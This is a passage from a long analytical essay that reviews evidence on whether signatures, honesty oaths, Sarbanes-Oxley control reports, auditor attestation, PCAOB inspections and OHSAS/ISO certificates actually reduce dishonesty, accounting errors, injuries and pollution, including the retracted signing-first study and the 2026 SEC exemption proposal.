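Many people also expect signatures to help make statements accurate, because someone who has to sign a statement may think harder about whether it is true. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports*, claimed that moving the signature line from the bottom of a form to the top could strengthen this effect at no cost.

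In the paper's two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people did a task, reported their earnings and travel expenses on a mock tax form, and received money according to what they wrote. Those who signed before filling in the form appeared to cheat less. The third study used records for 13,488 customers of a US car insurer, who had to report their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top seemed to have driven about 2,400 miles (10%) more than those who signed at the bottom, which the researchers took as a sign of honesty. Governments in several countries adopted the practice of signing first.

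Larger tests did not reproduce the 2012 finding that signing first reduces cheating. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six studies with 5,794 people, and none found the effect. The team included all five people who wrote the 2012 paper. The sixth study repeated the first of the 2012 experiments with 1,235 people. The team also noticed that the two groups of customers in the insurance data differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, although they were supposed to have been divided at random.

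The team published the data, and a group of anonymous researchers working with the blog Data Colada found a worse problem. The distances driven were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none above that, as if a random number generator had produced them. Thousands of people had supposedly written down their odometer readings, but the readings showed no tendency towards round numbers. Half of the starting readings for customers' first cars were in a different font from the rest and nearly duplicated them. Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, but could not tell from the file who. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021 (Mazar 2023, a note by one of its authors).

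The failed replication concerns where people sign, and there is much less evidence on whether signing is better than not signing. One experiment in each paper included a group that signed nothing, and in both, people who signed at the end of the form behaved no differently from that group. Executives also certify after the reporting is done, so this comparison is closer to an attestation than the comparison of signing positions is. Kristal and colleagues consider two experiments too few to settle the question, and one of the two comes from the retracted paper.

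A newer and much larger trial suggests that the wording people agree to does matter. For *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues had 44 researchers propose and select honesty oaths, then tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online game in which they could gain by evading tax. Ten oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect. Experts predicted which oaths would work better than laypeople did, but neither group identified the most effective ones. A legislator who drafts a certification without testing it may therefore choose ineffective wording.

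IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) presents the findings as a lesson for business, where people already swear the MBA Oath and the Dutch Banker's Oath. But the players made their promise before they could cheat, and they knew what they had earned. A chief executive signs a control report after the year's work. An oath might make her less willing to lie, but she still won't know about a doubt that a control owner left off a form.

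### Careers, lawyers and repeated audits

A finance chief in an experiment can choose the cautious figure without missing a bonus target or having to explain the result to a chief executive. Experiments may therefore make vague standards look more effective than they are at work, where there is more pressure to report good results. They may also understate the standards' effect, because no regulator will pursue a participant over an aggressive choice. The Gujarat trial avoids much of this problem because real auditors' fees and real plants' power supplies were at stake.

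Mock jurors do not face the same persuasion as real ones. In lawsuits against auditors, the plaintiff's lawyer tries to keep jurors out of "the weeds" of specific audit rules and appeals to their emotions, while the defence has to explain clearly how the work met technical standards (Gies College of Business, 2024). If the plaintiff's lawyer succeeds, the precision of a standard will affect verdicts less in court than it did in the laboratory. Most of these lawsuits settle, so a company's costs depend heavily on what the two sides' lawyers expect a jury to do.

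Several of the effects could weaken over time. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who re-test might eventually collude with the auditors, which a two-year trial would probably miss. They also note that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so random assignments in finance might have to last longer than a year. Longer assignments would save money but would give auditor and client more time to grow friendly. The players in the tax game took an oath for a single online session, whereas a chief executive signs every quarter. The wording may have less effect after many signatures.

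None of these experiments varied the wording of a duty across real companies and then counted the accidents, leaks or accounting errors that followed. The Gujarat trial measured pollution itself but kept the limits fixed, while the studies that changed the wording measured only a reporting decision or a verdict.

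## Sarbanes-Oxley control reports: what two decades of company data show

Companies have filed control reports under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act since November 2004, and hundreds of them later admitted that the accounts in the same filing were wrong. Researchers can therefore check signed statements about real companies against later events, which they could not do in the experiments.

### How many reports gave warning

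A company may report no weaknesses because its controls are good or because its managers kept quiet, so counting reported weaknesses can't measure honesty. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, instead studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose errors they could link to a control weakness that existed when the original accounts came out. All of these companies should have disclosed a material weakness at the time, but only 32.4% did. Most of the companies and their auditors had reported that control was effective, and the share that disclosed a weakness fell over the years.

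More recent data are similar. The GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts. Of these, 34% had received an adverse opinion on their controls (meaning the auditor found them ineffective) while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised once the problem was public.

Hindsight accounts for some of this. The test for a material weakness is whether there was a "reasonable possibility" of an error, and few people will argue that there wasn't after one has slipped through. Auditors routinely amend their control reports when a client restates. Even a careful manager may therefore have been unable to find some of the weaknesses in Rice and Weber's sample at the time. If so, 32.4% understates how well managers handled the weaknesses they could have found.

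Companies that needed to raise outside capital were less likely to warn of weaknesses, as were larger companies and those that paid their auditors more for non-audit work. The difficulty of foreseeing errors does not easily explain this pattern, because it should not depend on whether a company needs outside capital. Companies with new managers or a new auditor were more likely to report a weakness, perhaps because newcomers can blame their predecessors. Warnings were also more common where auditors put in more effort, so some of the companies that gave no warning probably had weaknesses that nobody had looked hard enough to find.

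Clients of the largest audit firms were also less likely to report control weaknesses before restating their accounts, but Rice and Weber are wary of this result because the same firms audit the accounts and so influence which companies have to restate. Their sample also cannot show how honestly companies report weaknesses that never lead to a restatement.

Most clean reports are never contradicted, because restatements are rare. According to SEC figures in the GAO's report, the yearly rate of material restatements in 2014–2016 was 1.5% for the largest companies and 4% for emerging growth companies. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 report a weakness and 20 later restate because of a weakness, reported or not. If a third of those 20 had reported it beforehand, 13 of the 900 clean reports were wrong, or about 1.4%. An investor who knew nothing about a company's controls would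 have put the risk at 2%, so a clean report hardly changes the estimate, while a reported weakness raises it to about 7%.

Real data only partly support that last step. The GAO cites 2019 research that found an association between reported weaknesses and restatements. But it also cites a 2024 report by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, that found reported weaknesses do not predict restatements.

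### What happened to the companies that gave warning

Rice and Weber next studied, with Biyu Wu, what happens to companies after they restate. *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, the American Accounting Association's press release for their 2015 article, describes 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand, and 314 of the other 525 acknowledged one when they restated. So 30% of the companies that admitted a weakness did so before restating.

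The companies that had given warning were about 6% more likely than those that had not to face SEC action, and 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action. They were also 15 to 26% more likely to replace a top executive within a year, and 6 to 9% more likely to change auditor. These estimates allow for the size of the misstatement, how long it lasted and how the share price reacted to the restatement. The pattern held even where there was evidence that someone had misstated the accounts on purpose.

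Rice, Weber and Wu think disclosing a control weakness hurts executives because they can no longer plausibly claim they didn't know about it. A clean control report would then protect against blame, as the file does for a company in the economists' cost model, but it would cost less than an honest report.

Differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap. In Rice and Weber's earlier study, companies in poor financial health or with a history of reporting problems were more likely to disclose a weakness. Such companies are also more likely to dismiss a chief executive or be sued, whether or not they disclose a weakness, and adjusting for the size of the error is unlikely to fully account for these differences.

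The sample includes only companies that restated, so it also leaves out the best outcome of candour, in which a company reports a weakness, repairs it and avoids an error. Suppose a chief executive who stays silent has a 10% chance of a restatement and a 30% chance of losing her job if one happens, an overall risk of 3%. If disclosure and repair halve the chance of a restatement but raise the chance of dismissal after one to 45%, her overall risk falls to about 2.3%. The study cannot show how often candour helps in this way, and it does not count any immediate harm from announcing a weakness.

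It is better evidence about enforcement. If regulators and courts punished companies for false control reports, the silent companies should have suffered more after restating, but they did not on any of the four measures. Rice, Weber and Wu want stricter enforcement but concede that it will be hard because control reporting involves so much judgement. The vague word "effective" makes it difficult to prove a report false, even years later when the error is known.

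### Reported weaknesses and fraud

Fraud by senior managers is a demanding test for control reports, because these managers can override the controls. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) examines 14,093 yearly auditor opinions from late 2004 to the end of 2007, of which 1,488 identified at least one material weakness. It uses settled shareholder lawsuits and enforcement actions by the SEC and the Justice Department to identify accounting frauds that came to light afterwards. Of the 127 cases found, more than 90% named the chief executive or the chief financial officer.

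Auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of the 127 frauds emerged. Donelson and colleagues matched companies that had a reported weakness with companies that did not but were similar in size, losses, growth and other ways. Within three years, fraud emerged at 2.49% of the companies with a weakness and 0.92% of the others, or about 35 and 13 companies in groups of 1,406. A reported weakness therefore signals a higher risk of fraud. But 91 of the 127 frauds followed a clean opinion, and more than 97% of the reported weaknesses had no known fraud behind them.

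A reported weakness might also attract lawyers and investigators, who would uncover frauds that stay hidden at other companies. Donelson and colleagues read the 36 legal complaints and found that only three mentioned the weakness. The result held without those three. Companies with weaknesses also scored more than twice as high as others on an index of accounting warning signs, such as unusual sales growth. This suggests they had more fraud and were not just more likely to be caught, though the index is an imperfect guide to fraud.

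Weaknesses predicted fraud only when they affected the entire company, as with undertrained accountants, an inadequate internal audit team or unreliable senior managers. Problems confined to one account or process, such as the daily comparison of card receipts with the ledger, did not predict it. Of 27 frauds already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, only five were in the part of the accounts that the weakness concerned. Many of the forms that companies compile for section 404 cover single processes. They may well prevent honest mistakes, but investors can learn little about fraud by senior managers from flaws in them.

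Donelson and colleagues also found that in 18 of the 35 cases where the auditor had reported a weakness, the company later received a clean opinion before the fraud emerged. They suggest that managers may have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fully repairing the weakness, which would be a harmful form of ritual compliance. These frauds took longer to emerge than the others, but this is weak evidence for that explanation, because the longer a fraud stays hidden, the more time the auditor has to issue a clean opinion.

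### Whether the executive's signature mattered

The SEC tried out personal certification shortly before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In June 2002, it ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their recent filings were accurate or explain why they could not. Most had until 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no meaningful stock market reaction, either to companies whose executives certified or to companies whose executives did not. Investors may already have known which companies had doubtful accounts, or they may have thought that an executive willing to publish false accounts would also swear to them.

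HealthSouth, a hospital company in Alabama, is an example of the latter. Its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, swore that its accounts were accurate on the August deadline. The SEC later alleged that the annual report he had vouched for overstated earnings by at least 4,700%. Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the Act's new certification provisions. Several former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud, and one, Weston Smith, admitted certifying a false report. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later, a civil judge, who needed less proof, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

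Scrushy's signature established that he had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove what he knew. Prosecutors have brought few cases under section 906 since then. The threat of prison may explain part of this by keeping executives honest, but probably not all of it, because so many companies that restated their accounts had filed clean control reports. Many of the signers probably believed what they signed, in which case the penalties in section 906 do not apply to them.

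Any deterrent effect would be hard to measure, because the certification rules cover every public company and leave no similar American companies to compare them with. Researchers have learned more from the auditor's attestation, since smaller companies are exempt from it.

### How the first audit standard produced paperwork

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a nonprofit body supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB writes the standards for these audits and inspects the firms that carry them out. Its first standard for control audits, from 2004, required an auditor to give an opinion on management's evaluation of the controls as well as on the controls themselves. The auditor could judge the evaluation only from records, and the standard treated inadequate documentation as itself a deficiency, so a control that worked could still count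 against a company if nobody had written it down.

Companies therefore had good reason to document and test any control an auditor might ask about, even if its failure would barely affect the accounts. The auditor then repeated much of the testing. Critics complained about the duplication and the fees, and the PCAOB used its 2006 inspections to check whether they were right. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) reports that the inspectors agreed that the audits were inefficient and too expensive.

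The PCAOB replaced the standard in 2007. It dropped the separate opinion on management's evaluation, told auditors to concentrate on the areas where a material error was most likely, and let them do less work at small and simple companies. These changes to what auditors had to examine cut the paperwork, but "effective" meant much the same as before and was no more precise.

Auditors issued fewer adverse opinions every year from 2005 to 2009. Companies may have fixed their weaknesses, or auditors may have become worse at finding them, as the SEC suspected. Rice and Weber's data support the SEC's suspicion. If repairs explained the decline, fewer companies would have had weaknesses, but those that still did should have been as likely as before to report them. Instead, among companies that restated their accounts, the share that had reported weaknesses beforehand fell.

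### Companies just above and below $75 million

For most of the Act's history, a company needed an auditor's attestation if the public held at least $75 million of its shares. A company at $76 million is probably very similar to one at $74 million otherwise, so comparing companies on either side of the threshold works a little like a randomised trial. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the threshold to study the requirement's early years. He found that compliance led companies to report earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but was costly enough to reduce the market value of small companies overall.

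McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited followed the comparison to 2015 and summarised their findings on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2019. They studied companies with between $25 million and $125 million of publicly held shares. Some companies' actual attestation status did not match their side of the threshold, so the estimates use the status that the threshold predicted. Attestation raised audit fees by about 50% and general overheads, which include the company's own compliance staff, by about 25%.

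The estimate for overheads is surprisingly high. It would mean an extra $5 million a year for a company with overheads of $20 million. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which the GAO cites, companies with a single location spent an average of about $700,000 on all their internal Sarbanes-Oxley work. Overheads also include sales staff and rent, so some of the 25% may come from differences between the companies that are unrelated to controls. The fee estimate is more plausible, because audit fees are a much narrower category and the GAO cites another study that found they rose by more than 50% when companies first became subject to attestation between 2004 and 2007.

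Regulators had expected the cost to fall as companies and auditors gained experience. Both premiums shrank in 2009 and 2010, but returned to roughly their early levels from 2011, after the PCAOB began pressing auditors to test controls more thoroughly. The temporary saving seems to have come from doing less work rather than from greater efficiency.

McCallen and colleagues found no sign that the money made companies' accounts more reliable. Companies with an attestation did not have fewer restatements or better scores on a standard measure of accounting quality. Companies without one were slightly more likely to disclose control problems, and their disclosures predicted later restatements just as well.

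Attestation may still have a moderate benefit that this evidence misses, because restatements are rare. If 2.5% of small companies restate in a typical year, a group of 400 will have about ten restatements, and a fall to seven could easily be chance. The count also depends on how many errors are found as well as how many are made. An auditor who tests controls may prevent one mistake and discover another that would otherwise have stayed hidden, leaving the count unchanged. Even so, an expensive requirement that has been in force for more than ten years should have some visible effect on the accounts if it works as well as its supporters say.

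### Why other studies favour attestation

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that small exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. It compares these savings with the losses at exempt companies that wrongly reported effective controls. These companies left their weaknesses unrepaired, which reduced their operating performance by $719 million in total. Investors were also slow to learn of the problems, which delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

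Adding the two losses together would exaggerate the case for attestation, because a delayed fall in share prices mostly moves money from investors who buy too early to those who sell in time. The $719 million is closer to a loss for everyone. For attestation to pay for itself on that figure alone, auditors would have had to prevent a little over half of it. That is possible, but audited companies also miss or conceal many weaknesses.

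McCallen et al. and Ge et al. can both be right. Every exempt company saves on fees, while only the minority that misreport suffer the losses. Losses from a few serious failures may exceed the total fees saved and still make little difference to the average company near the threshold. Whether attestation is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how one weighs a small, certain cost to every company against a large loss to the shareholders of a few.

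The evidence in the GAO's 2025 report also seems to favour attestation, but it is weaker. In a sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, 41 of 56 exempt companies (73%) cited both ineffective control and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of 44 companies subject to attestation (59%). A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Exempt companies are also mostly smaller and have fewer accountants, and every company in the sample had already made an error, so the comparison doesn't measure how many errors attestation prevents.

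Restatement rates for all companies are also mixed. In 2014–2016, small exempt companies restated at a yearly rate of 2.5%, compared with 2.7% for mid-sized companies that needed an attestation. Emerging growth companies, which are exempt but also young, had the highest rate. In a later count, exempt companies issued 77% of all restatements in 2021. But 60% of those came from shell companies that had raised money to buy another business, so the figure reflects that year's boom in shell companies more than the effect of attestation.

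### What happens when someone inspects the auditor

An auditor has a reason to overlook a weakness, because an adverse opinion makes the client more likely to dismiss the firm. PCAOB inspections counter this incentive. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence and publish the number of audits that fell short. From 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on the testing of controls.

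DeFond and Lennox used this change to test whether inspectors' criticism improves auditors' work. They calculated the share of each audit firm's inspected audits in which inspectors found fault with the control work, then followed the firm's later opinions on companies' controls for 2010 to 2013. They compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between strict and lenient firms. The predicted chance that a firm would issue an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% after a mild inspection report (the 10th percentile of criticism) to 5.2% after a severe one (the 90th).

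Self-protection probably doesn't fully explain the additional adverse opinions. The inspectors in this sample faulted only the testing behind an opinion, never the opinion itself, so issuing more adverse opinions would not have satisfied them. The criticised firms also became more likely to issue adverse opinions to clients whose accounts contained errors that nobody had yet announced. Fees rose at the larger audit firms, which is consistent with their having done more work.

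These results also bear on Power's theory that inspection mostly produces better evidence for the inspector. Some auditors told researchers that they had done the tests and just hadn't written them down. If that were generally true, criticism would have made the files tidier without changing the auditors' opinions. The opinions did change, so inspection improved at least some of the work behind the files.

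It also produced more paperwork. An audit committee member told the GAO that auditors at one company spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's changing demands, while PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. Both could be correct, because the standard lets auditors judge how much evidence is enough, and they learn how much from what inspectors criticise. One company's experience does not prove a general rise, but industry groups also told the GAO that inspectors were asking for more documentation of smaller issues.

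The evidence that inspection makes control reports more truthful is stronger than the evidence that it makes accounts more accurate. McCallen and colleagues found no gain in reliability near the $75 million threshold, even though their data include several years of tougher inspection.

### The sudden improvement in 2026

On 13 August 2026, the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest audit firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) compares them with results from the two previous years. The table gives the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on a company's accounts or controls.

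| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and Deloitte pointed to its use of AI alongside human judgement. Some improvement is plausible, since the rates had already fallen the year before, when the PCAOB had different leaders.

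George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains the whole fall. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a combined rate of 14% to 17%, about twice what the PCAOB reported. He puts the odds that random variation explains the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000, but those odds do not distinguish better audits from more lenient inspections or an easier selection of audits. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the rates would also drop if they chose less risky ones.

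Kramer's suspicion rests on events at the PCAOB. Under the Trump administration, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut the PCAOB's budget and required it to reduce its staff. In 2025, the PCAOB published the Big Four's results in March, along with a staff study of why they had improved. In 2026, it did not publish the results until August, and without a similar study. The four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date the year before. Audit firms can challenge draft findings before the board, and Kramer thinks the board may have removed some.

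Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the process is confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts with the final reports. Audit committees can, however, ask their own auditors whether the PCAOB dropped any findings. If audits improved, fewer Big Four clients should eventually have to restate their accounts for 2024 and 2025. If the inspectors became more lenient, DeFond and Lennox's results suggest that auditors will issue fewer adverse opinions without a matching fall in errors.

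### The proposal to exempt most companies

While these inspection reports were awaiting publication, the SEC was considering whether most companies need an auditor's attestation. Its May 2026 proposal included a $2 billion threshold and a five-year wait for new companies. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports the SEC's estimate that the proposal would exempt 80.8% of public companies, which account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares. Many of these companies are already exempt. Georgiev objects to judging the proposal by share value, because the law is meant to inform investors about each company, and good controls at other companies don't protect people who own shares in an exempt one.

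Umesh spreads the more than $400 million in fees at stake over about 1,700 companies, which comes to roughly $240,000 each. This is close to the $219,000 median rise in fees that the GAO measured when companies lost their exemption. The cost is heavy for a company with $75 million of publicly held shares but trivial for Reddit, which has $21 billion and would be exempt until it has been public for five years. Georgiev notes that several of the largest companies in this position are spin-offs, such as GE HealthCare. These are mature businesses that already obtain an attestation and count as new only because they recently separated from a parent company.

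The existing research is a poor guide to what would happen at such companies. The strongest evidence that attestation brings little benefit comes from companies with less than $125 million of publicly held shares. At a company twenty times larger, the fee matters less and an error can hurt many more investors. But Rice and Weber found that larger companies were less likely to report an existing weakness even when an auditor had to attest, so attestation may not be especially good at revealing problems there.

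Executives at exempt companies would still have to sign their own reports and certifications. The Center for Audit Quality, whose members earn the fees in question, urged the SEC to consider the effects on investor protection and the quality of accounts in its *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). Comments closed on 20 July, and the SEC had not adopted the proposal as of late October. According to the CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, the proposal sets no effective date, and exempt companies could choose to keep their auditor's attestation. Companies with good controls have the most to gain from keeping it, but investors may not reward them. The GAO reports the views of three credit rating agency representatives. Two said a voluntary attestation would raise their confidence in a company's accounts, and the third said it might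 not affect the rating.

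## ISO certificates and measured results: injuries, pollution and business survival

The $75 million threshold for auditor attestation was useful to researchers because companies on either side of it mostly did not choose whether the requirement applied to them. ISO certificates are harder to study because most organisations that hold one applied for it. If certified factories have fewer injuries than others, certification may have made them safer, or safer factories may be more likely to apply.

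Researchers try to separate these two effects by comparing plants before and after certification. Suppose plants that later got certified had 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, and similar plants that did not had 5. After certification, the figures were 3 and 4.5. The gap grew from 1 to 1.5, so only 0.5 could be due to certification. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. To make the comparison fairer, they usually first estimate how likely each plant was to seek a certificate, given its size, industry and past injuries, and then match each certified plant to uncertified plants with a similar likelihood.

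A buyer who wants a safe supplier can use the certificate even if certification doesn't make firms safer, as long as safer firms are the ones that get it. A government considering compulsory certification needs evidence that it does make firms safer, because a certificate can't identify the careful firms when every firm must have one.

### Injuries at American and Danish workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for workplace safety from 1999 until ISO 45001 replaced it in 2018. It required an organisation to identify hazards, assess risks and measure its safety controls.

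Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, matched certification records from 1995 to 2016 with workplace-level injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found that workplaces that later got certified already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

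LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from a certification body, gives figures from an earlier draft for the size of the first effect. Each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds that a workplace would get certified in the next two years, and each one that caused lost working time with 36% lower odds. At 21% per injury or illness, a workplace with three more than an otherwise similar one would have about half the odds of getting certified.

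LRQA and Bureau Veritas both sell these certificates. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) repeats the figures and adds that the research "eliminates all doubt". LRQA's podcast guest, the chair of ISO's committee on workplace safety, was more careful. He said that the evidence on the most severe cases was imprecise and that any extra benefit from ISO 45001 was still speculation.

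Certification bodies also supplied the list of certified workplaces, but the injury figures came from a survey that employers must answer by law. The survey covers a random sample of workplaces each year, so the analysis leaves out most certified sites. LRQA counts just over 1,300 certifications in the records, while BSI, another certification body, says the researchers focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces.

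The survey also misses many injuries. David Michaels, who ran the US workplace safety agency under President Obama, told Congress that an official estimate put the share it captures at between 40% and 70%. This doesn't bias the comparison if certified and uncertified employers miss the same share throughout. But if a workplace with 100 injuries a year recorded 60 of them before certification and 48 afterwards, it would show a 20% improvement without having prevented any. A real improvement could also look smaller than it was, because a safety management system requires better record-keeping.

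Danish data from the same year are less favourable. In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) used a national register of accidents from 2010 to 2018 to compare 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched ones. Two years before certification, the risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower at the workplaces that later certified. Three years after certification it was 15% lower, almost unchanged. The count of all reportable accidents did not improve either.

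Dyreborg and colleagues point out that some workplaces may have improved while preparing for the certificate, in which case the 14% would include part of the certificate's benefit. But preparation usually takes six to 18 months, according to the research on US manufacturers described below, so a gap that existed two years before certification probably reflects selection more than preparation. The margins of error in the Danish figures are wide enough to include a modest improvement after certification, but one as large as the American 20% would probably have shown up.

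Certified workplaces may also differ in how seriously they take the system. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces about their safety work. A small group of certified workplaces reported many procedures but few specific preventive measures, which looks like decoupling. An average across all certified workplaces mixes this group with those that use the system as intended.

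In Italy, Accredia (2024) used accident records from 2017 to 2021 to compare about 26,000 certified companies with similar uncertified ones, and called the results encouraging. Accredia accredits the country's certification bodies, so it has an interest in a favorable result.

### Smaller samples and single snapshots

Several older studies had worse data, and they show that comparisons can easily mislead in either direction. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) followed 211 certified US manufacturers and counted violations of safety regulations, not injuries. Two years before certification, these companies had 0.09 violations per 10,000 employees, compared with 0.64 in their industries. They then improved more than a control group over the two years they spent preparing for and obtaining the certificate.

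Lo and colleagues concluded that certification was more than ceremony. But they chose control companies with similar profitability, because collecting safety data on every listed manufacturer would have been too much work. The number of recorded violations also depends on how often inspectors visit. Finally, the study counted violations across each whole company but used the date of its first certificate, which might cover only one plant.

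*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2018) used a government survey of 5,147 companies in Spain. The survey covered a single period, so the study could not compare companies before and after certification.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified companies | Uncertified companies |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
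| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and certified companies had the higher rate. That difference is sensitive to single deaths because each figure is an average of the companies' own rates. One death at a firm with two employees would raise the certified average by 0.26, about half of the gap. Certified companies also tended to be larger, and a larger company is more likely to have had at least one death. Once Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues allowed for industry and size, certified companies had slightly fewer minor accidents, but certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation.

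Their clearest finding is that, across 51 industries, those with more minor and serious accidents had a larger share of certified companies. This can be consistent with the American evidence that safer workplaces certify, because dangerous industries may face more pressure to certify, while the safer firms within each industry find it easier. If so, comparisons that ignore industry will make certificates look worse than they are, and comparisons that ignore firms' earlier records will make them look better.

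I would expect some error in the Spanish labels as well.

More than a third of the companies surveyed counted as certified, a surprisingly high share given that Lo and colleagues put the worldwide total at 56,251 certificates in 2009. Some managers may have mistaken another safety system for OHSAS 18001, and the surveyors checked managers' answers against other records only where they could.

Lafuente and Abad (2018), in *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001*, also studied Spanish firms and found that the effect was weaker in sectors where work depends on know-how that is hard to write down, as one would expect of a standard that works through written procedures.

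The smallest of these studies, *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015), found no overall effect. It examined 998 injuries at three certified and three uncertified Iranian companies between 1999 and 2009. Injury rates hardly changed at two of the certified companies. At the third, the average fell from 15.9 injuries a year per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards. But the rate there had already fallen from 20.3 to 15.9 in the three years before the certification year, so the certificate may explain little of the improvement.

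This is weak evidence against the American estimate. At one of the companies, the yearly injury rate varied between about 2 and 9 before certification, and variation that large would hide a 20% improvement. Ghahramani and Summala also suspect that departments failed to record some injuries, perhaps deliberately, especially after certification.

### Quality certificates and business survival

ISO 9001 concerns the quality of products and services, so any effect on injuries would be a by-product. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) matched nearly 1,000 Californian companies, half of them certified. The certified companies were far less likely to go out of business. Among companies that survived, the certified ones had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Their injury rates fell only slightly, and the total cost of their injuries did not fall.

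A difference in the companies' earlier records makes the injury result harder to interpret. Before adoption, injury costs had risen by about 25% at the adopters but fallen by about 4% at the matched companies, according to the online appendix. ISO 9001 may have helped to stop a rise that would otherwise have continued, or the adopters may just have had a few bad years, in which case their injuries would probably have come down anyway.

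The survival result is almost too large to believe. In one of Levine and Toffel's estimates, a certified company's risk of closing was about 5% of a matched company's. Taken literally, this means that a quality certificate prevents 19 out of 20 closures. Few companies in the sample closed, and one version of the estimate uses only 94 companies, all from matched pairs in which at least one company closed.

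Levine and Toffel checked payment records and credit ratings and found that adopters were not in better financial shape beforehand. But an owner who expects to retire or lose a major customer is unlikely to spend months preparing for a certificate, and the previous year's payment record would not show either expectation.

Certificates can also help a company without changing how it works, because some customers buy only from certified suppliers. Among the manufacturers that Lo and colleagues studied, sales growth did not pick up while companies were preparing for the safety certificate, but it did in the first year after they got it, by a median of 2.6% relative to similar companies. Productivity began to rise during the preparation, which is harder to explain by customers' reactions because the companies were not yet certified.

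### Pollution and promises kept under inspection

*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 US plants regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after adjusting for the plants' earlier emissions and past violations. The plants reported their own emissions, though, and the Gujarat trial showed how far reported pollution can differ from real pollution when nobody checks.

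These plants also had government inspectors, which may partly explain why the certificates worked. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep promises to regulate themselves, using data on US plants under the same law from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of complying with the law.

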